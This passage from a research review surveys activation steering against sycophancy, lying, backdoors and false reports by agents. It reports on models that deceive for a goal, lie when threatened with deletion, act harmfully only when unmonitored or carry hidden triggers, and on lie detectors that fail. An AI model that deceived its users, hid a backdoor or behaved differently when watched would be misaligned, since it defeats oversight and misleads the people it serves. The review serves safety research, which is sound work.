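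*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found a similar trade-off when the prompt offered new information. It compared how often models adopted claims from the user and the same claims from a credible source, such as a textbook or a tool. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time and the source's 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Half of these claims were correct, so the less sycophantic model also missed useful corrections. Prompts and steering meant to reduce sycophancy lowered both rates, and the two drops had correlations of about 0.9.

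Steering was the weakest of these remedies. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced how often the model yielded to the user from 57.4% to 55.0%, while accuracy on a set of trivia questions fell from 62.4% to 21.6%. Stronger evidence for a shared mechanism comes from another intervention, in which Shapira and colleagues set to zero 1,000 weights chosen using only examples of sycophancy. This lowered yielding to 37.5% and left most other abilities intact, but the model also accepted fewer correct suggestions from reliable sources.

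### A search for capitulation in two small models

The methods so far assume that some direction in the activations corresponds to giving in. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, tested this assumption before trying to steer. They asked Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B trivia questions and then challenged each answer in four ways: with plain doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal or a claim that everyone else disagreed. Qwen replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 41.8% of cases, and Llama did so in 43.1%.

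Aamir and Bin Adil built each candidate direction by comparing challenges that made the model give in with challenges to the same question that did not. Keeping the question the same prevents the direction from merely encoding topics on which the model is easy to sway. They used the residual stream at the last token before the reply and scored each direction by the probability that it ranks a case of giving in above a case of holding firm, where 0.5 is chance.

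They then tested the direction on questions not used to build it, and repeated the procedure with shuffled labels to see what score meaningless data would produce. As a positive control, they used the same method to detect whether the prompt contained a challenge. They had decided in advance that a usable direction must score at least 0.70 and higher than the shuffled-label result.

| Score | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
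|---|---|---|
| On the questions used to build the direction | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| On held-out questions | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Needed to beat shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Positive control, held-out questions | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Qwen's direction narrowly beat the shuffled labels but fell well short of the 0.70 threshold, and Llama's failed both tests. Aamir and Bin Adil had planned to test interventions only on a direction that passed both tests, so they ran none.

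In an early trial with 52 examples from 13 questions, Qwen's direction scored 0.81 on the data used to build it and 0.53 on held-out questions. A study that tested only on the first set could have reported success, because with so few examples a difference of averages can separate almost any two groups.

The null result covers one direction at one position in two very small models. Aamir and Bin Adil say that larger models, attention heads or combinations of directions might still work. A direction could also change behaviour without predicting it well, because pushing an activation far along a direction is different from observing its ordinary variation. Lee's vector came from the same position in a larger Qwen model and did stop capitulation, but not selectively.

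The behavioural results matter for testing future vectors, because a vector that passes a test with one kind of pressure may fail with another. Qwen gave in most often to plain doubt (50%, against 38% for the emotional appeal), while Llama gave in most often to the emotional appeal (52%, against 38% for plain doubt).

### Steering selected attention heads

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that steering can reduce capitulation without making a model stubborn, in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They had Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B answer TruthfulQA questions in free text, challenged the answers and trained a probe on each attention head to detect capitulation. They then steered the heads with the most accurate probes, much as inference-time intervention does to improve truthfulness.

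| | Gemma, unsteered | Gemma, steered | Llama, unsteered | Llama, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned | 40.7% | 34.4% | 51.7% | 25.0% |
| Accuracy before the challenge | 52.4% | 54.8% | 51.8% | 51.2% |
| Accuracy after the challenge | 42.6% | 53.6% | 37.2% | 49.3% |
| Corrections, share of all questions | about 12% | about 18% | about 12% | about 11% |

The last row is calculated from the other three. Unsteered Llama was right on 51.8% of questions and kept 48.3% of those answers, which is 25.0% of all questions. Its accuracy after the challenge was 37.2%, so it must have corrected wrong answers on the other 12.2%. Steering halved Llama's capitulation and only slightly reduced its corrections, while Gemma made more corrections with steering than without it.

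Part of Llama's improvement may not depend on the direction, because random directions in the heads also lowered its capitulation rate, to 42.7%. In Gemma, random directions raised the rate slightly. Steering helped less on other question sets. On MMLU, it lowered Llama's rate from 63.9% to 58.8%, and a prompt to stay truthful gave about the same rate (58.3%).

Steering the residual stream instead barely changed Gemma's capitulation rate, although a probe on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy. This supports Buchan's suggestion that the residual stream may mix signals that are separate in individual heads. Such mixing doesn't fully explain why Lee's vector suppressed corrections, because Lee also gave the model no chance to reason. Running the head-level method with and without full replies would help distinguish the two explanations.

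A model that corrects its answer when a user expresses vague doubt may still reject a correct claim. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tests this for a training method by having the user suggest the right answer to 1,000 questions that the model first got wrong. The trained version of Qwen accepted 79.6% of these corrections. The same test would work for steering.

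### Borrowing a sceptical persona

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) used role vectors from an existing library, none of them built from examples of sycophancy. Each vector is the difference between a model's activations when it plays a role and when it acts as its usual assistant. The team added the vectors for Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate to Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, and chose the strengths using separate sycophancy questions.

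The main test had 300 philosophy questions on which the user stated an opinion and the model chose between two answers. On average, the three role vectors reduced the log-odds of the agreeing answer 68% as much as CAA did in Gemma, and 98% as much in Qwen. The Skeptic vector lowered the agreement rate from 59.7% to about 50% in Gemma and from 84% to about 66% in Qwen.

These scores are hard to interpret. A score of 50% could mean that the model ignored the user's opinion or that it always chose option A, since each question appeared with the options in both orders. In Qwen, random vectors of the same size also reduced agreement on average, and their effects varied so much that those of the role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random mean. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports strong control in both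 directions with a different method, but it also tested only multiple-choice questions.

To check whether steering had made Qwen contrary, Kelkar and colleagues collected its written replies to eight true claims and eight false ones. Qwen gave the correct fact every time, whether it was steered with the Skeptic vector, the Judge vector or CAA, or not steered at all. An earlier keyword count had scored Judge 14 out of 16 and CAA only 9, partly because it missed correct replies, such as the CAA-steered model agreeing that 2 + 2 = 4.

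Eight true claims are too few to rule out a serious side effect. If a vector made the model contradict one in five users who were right, the model would still have a 17% chance of agreeing with all eight claims. The false claims were too easy to reveal a benefit from steering, because the unsteered model already rejected them.

### One vector or several

A vector built for one form of sycophancy may have little effect on another. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) built one vector from replies that accepted a false fact and another from replies that adopted the user's opinion. In Gemma 3 12B, the vectors were similar (cosine 0.84) and each worked on both forms. In Llama 3.1 8B, they were nearly unrelated (cosine −0.11). Llama's opinion vector could change opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while its factual vector changed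 it by only 19.

Steering Llama with both vectors at separate strengths reduced its sycophancy to 9% on facts and 7% on opinions, compared with 11% and 14% for one combined vector. Baez and colleagues did not test whether either approach preserved agreement with correct claims. Shapira and colleagues found that their factual steering didn't consistently reduce flattering feedback or validation of users' personal views. It also doubled how often Llama reversed a moral judgement under pressure, from 33% to 66%.

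Vennemeyer and colleagues tried to separate sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement, using arithmetic and simple facts that the model reliably knew. The two had almost the same direction in early layers but separate directions in the middle layers. In Qwen3 30B, adding the vector for sycophantic agreement raised that behaviour by an average of 16.6 points across layers, while genuine agreement and praise typically changed by no more than about one point.

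The toy experiment shows that steering can add sycophancy without disturbing genuine agreement. It doesn't show that steering can remove sycophancy, which developers also need, because the unsteered model almost never accepted a false claim in these tests. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested removal on harder TruthfulQA questions, where the unsteered model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers. Subtracting the vector lowered this to 45.3%, while genuine agreement went from 6.2% to 6.0%. In proportion to their starting levels, false agreement fell by 9% and genuine agreement by 3%, so steering was still partly selective on harder questions but left most of the false agreement in place.

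## Honesty and deception: from true-or-false statements to lying for a purpose

Sycophancy is one reason a model may say something false when it could have answered correctly. Researchers who steer for honesty more broadly have measured at least four things, and a steering vector can change one without changing the others. Suppose a model tells a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

| Target | What decides it | The Sydney answer |
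|---|---|---|
| Truth of a statement | The facts | False, whoever says it |
| Accuracy | Whether the model's answers match the facts | Wrong |
| Honesty | Whether the model says what it represents as true | Dishonest only if the model represents Canberra as the capital |
| Deception for a purpose | Whether the model misleads someone to reach a goal | Deceptive if the model says it to sell a flight to Sydney |

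A model can also mislead without saying anything false, by leaving out the one fact that matters.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy, which many earlier honesty tests did not do. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Most leading models did well on truthfulness tests but often lied when a prompt pressured them to.

Researchers need to know what a model believes before they can call its statement a lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) takes a model's belief to be what it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving show in *Did you lie?* that many models trained to lie do not verifiably hold the opposite belief. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may now believe it, or may repeat it automatically. Steering that model back to "blue" would make it more accurate but wouldn't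 show that it had stopped lying.

### Directions from short statements

Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2024), studied the simplest target, the truth of short statements such as which country a city is in. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, describe how that study compared directions by their effect on the model's own verdict. The model labels a statement TRUE or FALSE, and s is the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. The experimenter steers the activations of false statements and calculates the normalised indirect effect:

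NIE = (s\* − s⁻) / (s⁺ − s⁻)

Here s⁻ is the average for false statements, s⁺ the average for true ones, and s\* the average for false statements after steering. If s⁻ is −0.6, s⁺ is 0.8 and s\* is 0.1, the NIE is 0.5, which means steering has moved the average halfway from "false" to "true".

The difference-of-averages direction changed the model's true-or-false verdicts most, even on kinds of statements that Marks and Tegmark had not used to build it. In Llama 2 7B, a logistic regression classifier was better at telling true statements from false ones, but its direction was less effective for steering.

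This is good evidence that the model uses the direction when it judges a statement, but much weaker evidence about honesty, because the model was labelling text that somebody else wrote. Levinstein and Herrmann found that earlier classifiers of this kind failed on negated statements, which suggests that they had learned something that merely correlated with truth in their training data.

Inference-time intervention went beyond true-or-false statements to the answers a model generates, and it doubled Alpaca's score on TruthfulQA. But TruthfulQA's questions are about popular misconceptions, so the higher score could mean either that the model now states what it represents as true or that it now avoids anything that sounds like a myth. Neither explanation involves a motive to deceive.

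Later results on TruthfulQA are less encouraging. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* cites a Google DeepMind report in which trained steering vectors no longer beat prompting on Gemini 1.5 v2. In a pilot experiment in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), adding a "dishonesty" direction to honest models had effects that were negligible or inconsistent between architectures. Raj's hallucination vectors raised written hallucination scores whether they were added or subtracted, which also gives little reason to expect reliable control.

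### From simple facts to a motive for lying

Bajwa and Poesio ran the most direct test of whether a direction from simple facts carries over to lying for a purpose. They gave 306 true facts to Llama 3.1 8B twice, once with a system prompt that called the assistant honest and once with one that called it deceptive. They cut the last five words from each fact, so that it could still end truthfully or falsely, and compared the activations over the remaining text, which was identical in both cases.

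They then tested the direction on two sets of scenarios that give the model a reason to lie. AI Liar has 27 situations in which the assistant has a goal, and Roleplaying has 371 in which a character gains by lying.

Bajwa and Poesio used two measures. In the first, the model read a transcript and classified the assistant in it as deceptive or not. They steered only the transcript and calculated the NIE. In the second, the model wrote its own reply under steering, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the reply for deception from 1 to 10. Bajwa and Poesio scaled the direction so that a dose of 1 moved the average honest activation to the average deceptive one. The NIE figures below are for the difference of averages.

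| | Simple facts | AI Liar | Roleplaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIE at a dose of 2 | 1.53 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Deception rating, unsteered replies | – | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Largest change in rating, any direction or dose | – | 1.4 | 1.3 |

On simple facts, steering moved the model's verdict by more than the full gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. When the scenario included a motive to lie, steering moved the verdict far less and barely changed the written replies. Stronger steering would not have helped, because coherence in Roleplaying had already dropped to about 3 or 4 out of 10 at the extreme steering strengths.

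The same gap appeared for a direction meant to detect high-stakes situations. On conversations unlike the training data, it moved the model's verdict by 1.34 but raised the rating of the model's written replies only from 1.67 to 2.38. For sycophancy, the difference of averages at a dose of 1 raised the rating of the replies from about 1 to more than 9, but it moved the verdict in the opposite direction and made the text much less coherent.

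Each rating is an average over 24 replies from one small model, and nobody checked the judge against human ratings, so the study can miss moderate effects. Still, a developer who measured only the model's verdicts would have expected far more control over lying than the written replies showed.

### Inducing a lie and suppressing one

Bajwa and Poesio point out that they steered only examples that began without deception, so their experiment tests whether steering can induce it, whereas a safety team wants to suppress it. Inducing and suppressing deception need separate tests because a question usually has many wrong answers and few right ones. Steering that disrupts a model's recall can make it lose the right answer, but steering in the opposite direction will not necessarily restore that answer. Subtracting a deception vector from an honest reply does not test suppression either, since there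 is no deception to remove.

In Roleplaying, however, the experiment came close to testing suppression. The honest and deceptive versions of each scenario share a prompt and differ only in a prewritten answer. When Bajwa and Poesio removed that answer, the unsteered model wrote fairly deceptive replies, which explains the rating of 6.7. There was therefore deception for negative doses to suppress, but they changed the rating by no more than 1.3.

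*Rift* (2026) shows that inducing lies can look easier than it is. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, a direction separated lies from honest answers well. Adding it to the model removed the correct word from its answers to all eight test questions, which looked like lying. But the new answers included "Harmony" in place of Mercury and "Snowfall" in place of Everest, which would not deceive anyone. Subtracting the direction from a lying model did not restore the correct answer to any of the eight questions. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) argues that lies should be graded by quality, because a convincing lie is more dangerous than an obvious falsehood, and by that standard *Rift* did not induce any lies.

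Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, had more success with QwQ-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They built a vector by contrasting a neutral prompt with one that threatened the model with deletion if it told the truth. They then asked it about simple facts and told it that it could lie or be honest. Steering raised the rate of lying from zero to 40%, while 8% of replies broke the prompt's rules. In one published example, the model's reasoning treats the mention of lying as a hint that the user wants a lie, so some of these lies may be mistaken attempts to comply.

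The same study used a different vector to test whether steering could suppress deception in role-play. In one scenario, the model is a prison guard's assistant that smuggles contraband, and a user asks how drugs are getting in. A judge scored deception from 0 to 1. Steering towards honesty lowered the average from 0.70 to 0.59, somewhat less than a one-sentence instruction to be honest, which lowered it to 0.53.

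### Instructed lies and spontaneous ones

The clearest success in both directions comes from *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026). Luikham gave Llama 3.1 70B a true fact and a question about it, with prompts that either told the model to deceive or only gave it an incentive to. In one incentive prompt, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where an unguarded press has injured a worker, and reporting the injury will bring heavy fines.

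Luikham built separate vectors from instructed and spontaneous deception, and for fabrication (saying something false) and omission (leaving something out). Each vector was the difference between average activations at the last token of the prompt, and Luikham added it at 14 layers. GPT-4.1 Mini rated deception from 0 to 100. The table gives the average ratings when Luikham subtracted each vector at a dose of 1, along with the range for six random directions.

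| Prompt and kind of deception | Unsteered | Instructed vector | Spontaneous vector | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive, omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 | 44.7 to 59.9 |
| Incentive, fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 4.1 to 10.5 |
| Instruction, omission | 79.9 | 14.3 | 40.2 | 79.3 to 81.0 |
| Instruction, fabrication | 91.0 | 6.9 | 37.8 | 82.7 to 92.3 |

The vector built from instructed omission suppressed spontaneous omission almost as well as the vector built from spontaneous omission, while random directions did not suppress it. Coherence stayed above 90 out of 100 in all these tests. Adding the vectors also induced deception. On the incentive prompts, fabrication rose to 84.8 with the instructed vector and 45.9 with the spontaneous one, but never exceeded 7.3 with a random direction.

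Spontaneous fabrication was rare, so Luikham also looked separately at the scenarios in which the unsteered model had fabricated. The instructed vector turned 97% of those replies honest and the spontaneous one 86%, which would fit 28 and 25 of 29 scenarios. Random directions turned 35% honest, which is high for arbitrary vectors. In some of these scenarios the model may have been close to answering honestly, so that any disturbance could change its reply. Without the random control, a vector that worked no better than a random direction might have looked promising.

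Luikham hand-labelled 120 replies, and the judge agreed on whether a reply was deceptive in 82% to 85% of cases. Agreement fell to 73% at the strongest dose, where the text had begun to break down. GPT-5 mini generated the scenarios, and all the results come from one model.

It is hard to say why this worked so much better than Bajwa and Poesio's attempt. Luikham used a model with nearly nine times as many parameters, steered more layers and took the vectors from a different position. The training data also differed. Luikham's instructed examples already had a setting, a fact and a person asking about it, and lacked only the motive, while a truncated fact about Pluto has none of these. Vectors built from deception in a realistic setting may carry over to other such settings even if vectors from bare facts do not.

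### A good lie detector can be a poor steering vector

Luikham's best steering vectors came from the last token of the prompt, where a classifier could hardly detect spontaneous deception. The classifier ranked a deceptive case above an honest one only 60% of the time at that position, compared with 98% for a classifier applied to the reply. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that vectors recorded just before an answer steer better than vectors recorded during it.

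*The Agent Knew* (2026) found a similar split in false reports written by an agent. The direction that predicted lies did not reduce them, even at very high steering strengths. A separate honesty direction lowered the share of false reports to 45%, compared with 67% for a random direction. In a second test on 196 new episodes, the share fell from 75% to 49%. Compared with the unsteered agent, 47 reports in that test stopped being lies and 11 became lies. The honesty direction did not reduce false reports when the agent continued the task under steering.

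Detectors also fail on new kinds of lie. Al Zami and colleagues tested them on questions about hazardous topics that Llama 3.3 70B could answer but claimed it couldn't. Nearly all of its lies were denials of knowledge, and the same words, "I do not know the answer", are honest when the model really doesn't know. A standard probe rated a lie as more deceptive than an honest reply only 12% of the time, much worse than guessing. Directions built from role-play with deceptive and honest characters responded mainly to the wording. At the model's middle layer, they did no better than random directions when the lie and the honest denial were the same sentence. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* reports that each of the five linear probes it tested also rated honest statements as more deceptive than lies on at least one new dataset.

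These failures matter for selective steering because, if the classifier labels a false "I do not know" as honest, the target and mirror methods would not change it.

### One honesty vector in several settings

Selective steering has nevertheless produced the largest gains in honesty so far. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, a post extending experiments by Herbster and colleagues, took one honesty direction from Llama 3.3 70B and applied it to several kinds of dishonesty.

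The tests include MASK and Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors must lie to the crew to win. The team steered only the impostors, so a rise in crew wins suggests that the impostors became more honest. They also tested a copy of the model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The last row of the table shows how often a judge preferred the steered model's answers to the unsteered model's on ordinary tasks.

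| Test | Unsteered | Fixed vector | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty on MASK | 53.6% | 77.1% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Among Us games won by the crew | 49% | – | 95% | 80% |
| Honesty on MASK, misaligned copy | 46.2% | – | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Preferred on ordinary tasks | 50% | about 9% | about 9% | about 42% |

This is a strong form of transfer, because the vector stayed the same while the reason for lying changed from an instruction to a game to a change in the model's weights. On MASK, the target method removed about 60% of the dishonesty, compared with about 15% in an earlier evaluation of steering. On AuditBench, an investigator tries to discover what a model's trainers have taught it to hide. The investigator found the hidden behaviour in 83% to 91% of cases with the vector, compared with 42% to 44% without steering.

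But the target method's answers lost to the unsteered model's about nine times out of ten on ordinary tasks. The team left the fixed vector out of the Among Us test so that poor play could not be mistaken for honesty, but the target method did just as badly as the fixed vector on ordinary tasks. Some of the rise to 95% may therefore come from impostors who play badly, which makes the mirror method's 80% more convincing.

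A person who asks a model to play Among Us also wants it to lie. A vector that makes the model confess when it plays the impostor might also spoil its fiction, or make it reveal a password it should protect. Honesty steering therefore needs its own test of control specificity, one that includes secrets the model ought to keep.

The team estimates about a 60% chance that vectors from a trusted model still work after realistic fine-tuning, and about a 40% chance that the method can run all the time without retuning for each use.

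A developer who counts only lies could choose a steering strength that is too high. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), an agent's rate of honest outcomes peaked at a strength of 2.0. At 2.5, the agent was dishonest even less often, but more of its runs ended in an invalid outcome.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase or date. Researchers can build such a model deliberately, and it resembles one that conceals a goal. "Simple probes can catch sleeper agents", an earlier post from Anthropic, reported that probes built from a few simple questions could detect this behaviour, which made the direction those probes use an obvious candidate for steering.

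In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues used steering to try to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to eight billion parameters. They were concerned about the thousands of "abliterated" models shared online, which anonymous users have edited to remove refusal and could also have backdoored. Steering with a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post had no more effect than steering with random directions. The team also found no single steering intervention that could disable the backdoor in every model of a family and leave the models usable.

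A direction built from the trigger did better, but it is of little use to someone who doesn't know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers, as Raj's results on GSM8K had suggested.

An experimenter who already has examples of the backdoor in action can do more. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues used steering vectors to make about 80% of backdoored responses safe, and transferred the vectors from one model to another. Such tests need careful scoring, though. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture* reanalysed a similar method with a measure that allows for the different ways a model can refuse. The method's success rate fell from 75% to 28% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 95% to 46% in Llama 2 7B, and the layer that had seemed best in Llama no longer scored highest.

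Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known harmful action and trained steering vectors to produce it, hoping to use the vectors to find the trigger. The method recovered the trigger in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Vectors trained on one example

If a model misbehaves only on rare and unknown inputs, a developer can't collect contrast pairs. One alternative is to train a vector on a single prompt x so that the model becomes more likely to give a chosen reply y:

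v\* = argmaxᵥ log p(y | x, v)

Here p(y | x, v) is the probability that the model gives the reply y when v is added to its activations. The developer can also minimise the probability of an unwanted reply, or combine the two.

*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* tests this on Poser, a set of role-play choices between a harmful and a harmless action. Some of Poser's models choose the harmful action only when the prompt implies that nobody is monitoring them. The Poser team had tried CAA, using only prompts on which the models behaved well. Both adding and subtracting the resulting vector made the models choose the harmful action, so the vector would have passed a test that only checked whether adding it induced harmful choices.

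The single-example vectors also came from prompts where the model behaved well. The table shows how often the best of them reversed one model's choice.

| Unsteered choice | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless (monitored) | 93.4% | 1.1% |
| Harmful (not monitored) | 15.9% | 83.4% |

This vector can both induce and suppress the behaviour, which the CAA vector failed to do. But these results are for the best of many vectors, and the effect depended on which example the vector came from. The results also cover one model, which only had to answer A or B.

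The same study examined text written by Gemma 2 2B. When the experimenter starts the model's answer with a falsehood, such as that Einstein is best known as a musician, the model tends to write "Just kidding!" and then give the correct facts. Steering removed the "Just kidding!", but the model still switched to the correct facts, so measuring the effect of steering by searching for the phrase would have greatly overstated it.

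A vector trained on one example can also change behavior well beyond what it was trained to change. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* tested four vectors, each trained to make a model write one kind of harmful code. When asked about its wish, the steered model mentioned "power" in 4 to 18 of 100 replies. It never did so without steering or with a vector that only removed refusals.

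## Tool-using agents and production models

Researchers built and tuned most of the vectors described so far on single messages, and developers will be tempted to reuse those settings to control agents. An agent works in a loop. It reads its instructions and a list of tools, writes a tool call in a fixed format, receives the tool's output and continues until the task is done.

The same steering vector has different effects in a tool-using agent than in a chat. Agent prompts are longer, so a vector added at every token edits many more activations, and if the model stores the edited activations, they also affect the text it generates later. Much of the prompt comes from tools, so the vector can also change how the model processes a search result or a file. Small errors can do more harm in a tool call, which can fail because of one misplaced bracket, than in a chat reply, where a person can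 ignore an odd word. A small change in the first turn can also alter the whole run, because later actions depend on earlier ones.

### Switching a tool call

Choosing a tool is the part of an agent's work most like a toy task, because each request has a known right tool. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) makes a vector for each tool by averaging the model's activations over two or three requests that call for it. To switch the model from one tool to another, the experimenter adds the difference between their vectors once, at the last token of the prompt. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) describes the result as highly accurate when the model picks from a menu in a single turn. The model also fills in the arguments the new tool requires.

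The arguments matched the new tool, much as the model's next step followed from the edited state in the quaternion puzzle. This is weaker evidence than the puzzle result because once the model has written the new tool's name, it can look up the required arguments in its prompt. Steering may therefore have changed only the name. Steering at the last layer can change only the first token of the output, so it can't switch the model between two tools whose names both start with "get".

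### The same vector in chat and in an agent

The most detailed comparison of the two settings is *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026). Pinto tested vectors that raise or lower refusal in six models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, using a range of steering strengths in both settings. Each test used about 200 requests. The agent setting put the same requests inside a ReAct prompt, a common format in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The tools were dummies with fixed outputs.

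Pinto fitted an S-shaped curve to the refusal rate among coherent answers and compared half-effect strengths, the strengths at which the curve is halfway between its lowest and highest levels. The table covers the vectors that raise refusal, except for one result that Pinto excluded.

| Model | Half-effect strength in chat | Half-effect strength in the agent | Agent as a share of chat |
|---|---|---|---|
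| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | 121% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% |

The units differ between models, so only the last column can be compared across rows. The change for the smaller Qwen model could easily be due to chance.

The fitted curve had almost the same maximum in chat and in the agent, so the vectors still worked in the agent. However, they needed a different strength, as the theory of strength curves would suggest. A developer who tuned Qwen2.5 7B to half effect in chat and kept that strength would steer the agent at 1.6 times its half-effect strength. Doing the same with Llama would steer the agent too weakly.

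Pinto's earlier work had summarised each model with a single ratio, the effect of steering in the agent divided by its effect in chat at one strength. A ratio above 1 suggested that the agent setting amplifies steering, and a ratio below 1 that it weakens it. A simple calculation shows why this can mislead. Suppose the effect of steering at strength α, as a percentage of its maximum, is:

E(α) = 100 / (1 + (m/α)^s)

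Here m is the steering strength that produces half the full effect, and s sets how steeply the effect rises. A hypothetical model might have m = 30 and s = 6 in chat, and m = 20 and s = 2 when used as an agent.

| Strength | Effect in chat | Effect in the agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 50% | 6.2 |
| 30 | 50% | 69% | 1.4 |
| 40 | 85% | 80% | 0.94 |
| 60 | 98% | 90% | 0.91 |

An experimenter would report strong amplification after testing only at strength 20 but weakening after testing only at 60, even with the same two curves. The half-effect strengths show that the agent needs less steering to reach half the full effect.

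The same thing happened in the real models. The ratio ranged from 10.05 to 0.84 in Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.07 to 1.11 in Llama, and it crossed 1 in all five cases Pinto scored this way. Two models can also have nearly the same ratio when their half-effect strengths have moved in opposite directions. For example, Llama's ratio was 1.00 at a strength of 9, and Qwen2.5 7B's was 1.04 at a strength of 53. Such matches were uncommon, however, with overlapping margins of error in nine of the 80 pairs of readings Pinto compared.

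### A broken curve and a failed forecast

The excluded result came from steering OLMo 2 7B to refuse. Its fitted half-effect strength rose from 16.7 in chat to 37.1 in the agent, but the agent's value is unreliable because strong steering made most of its answers incoherent. At a strength of 30, only 23% of the answers were coherent, and nearly all of those were refusals. At 43, two of 200 answers were coherent and the effect on refusal had vanished. The fitting program included this collapse in the curve and placed the midpoint where the effect was already falling. If the increase had been valid, it would have been the clearest sign that agents can need more steering.

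Using the strength at which the effect first passed the halfway mark gave the opposite result, with the agent needing about 3.6 units less than chat. Pinto rejected both numbers because the data did not determine the shift. That left Llama as the only model that clearly needed more strength in the agent, and its result is fragile. When Pinto dropped the highest strengths, where the vector's effect could no longer be distinguished from that of random vectors, the margin of error for Llama's shift included zero.

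Pinto hoped to predict the shift without running the agent, using the model's next-token probabilities under steering. This predictor ranked the first four models correctly, and the ranking was still correct when a fifth was added. Before testing Gemma, Pinto registered a forecast that it would need more strength in the agent and that its shift would be the largest after scaling for activation size. Gemma instead needed 38% less strength. Billa's logit-lens score, which had predicted steering success for simple concepts within one setting, predicted the shift much less accurately than guessing the average. Neither measurement can replace testing a range of strengths in the agent.

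The cause of the shift is uncertain. Activations were 9% to 14% smaller in the agent setting, so a push of a given size was relatively larger there. This would lower the half-effect strength in every model, which doesn't fit Llama, and the difference in activation size is too small to explain a drop to 63% in Qwen2.5 7B. The chat prompt also included an instruction encouraging compliance, which the agent prompt lacked, so some of the shift may come from that instruction rather than the agent format.

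The experiment also provides little evidence about long contexts. The ReAct wrapper added only about 150 tokens, whereas a coding agent may read many thousands. Pinto could confirm that 73% of Llama's runs used all five turns at the half-effect strength, but only 4% did in the weakest case. The results therefore mostly measure the effect of changing the format. They are good evidence that a strength tuned in chat can be wrong for an agent, but they give little indication of how wrong it will be after fifty tool calls.

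### What a model says about itself and what it does

A developer could try to avoid some of this testing by asking the steered model how it would behave. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering changes a model's behaviour along with its description of itself. It compared nine ways of building a steering vector in four models with seven or eight billion parameters.

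The researchers measured behaviour with two games from psychology. In one, the player turns over cards for points and loses if a bad card appears. In the other, the player pumps up a balloon that may burst. They measured self-description with a general personality questionnaire and another about willingness to take specific risks. They read each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, and ran the games and questionnaires in separate conversations so that neither could influence the other.

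The nine methods fall into four groups. The effect in the table is the difference between adding and subtracting the vector, divided by the standard deviation of the same difference for random vectors. Kocielnik and colleagues counted an effect as real if it was more than 3.5 of these standard deviations from the average for random vectors, in the intended direction. The figures are medians.

| Source of the vector | Example | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-description |
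|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game | "Flip as many cards as possible" | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices in the game | Situations where it took more or less risk | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | "seeks thrills and adventure" | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | "outgoing, energetic, sociable" | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from descriptions and personality profiles passed the threshold in 31 of 40 tests of self-description and in none of the 40 tests of behaviour. Stronger steering did not remove this difference. A developer who steered with these vectors and checked the result with a questionnaire would think the model had become more cautious or more daring, when its play had hardly changed. Bajwa and Poesio found a similar difference for deception, where steering changed the model's verdicts far more than its replies.

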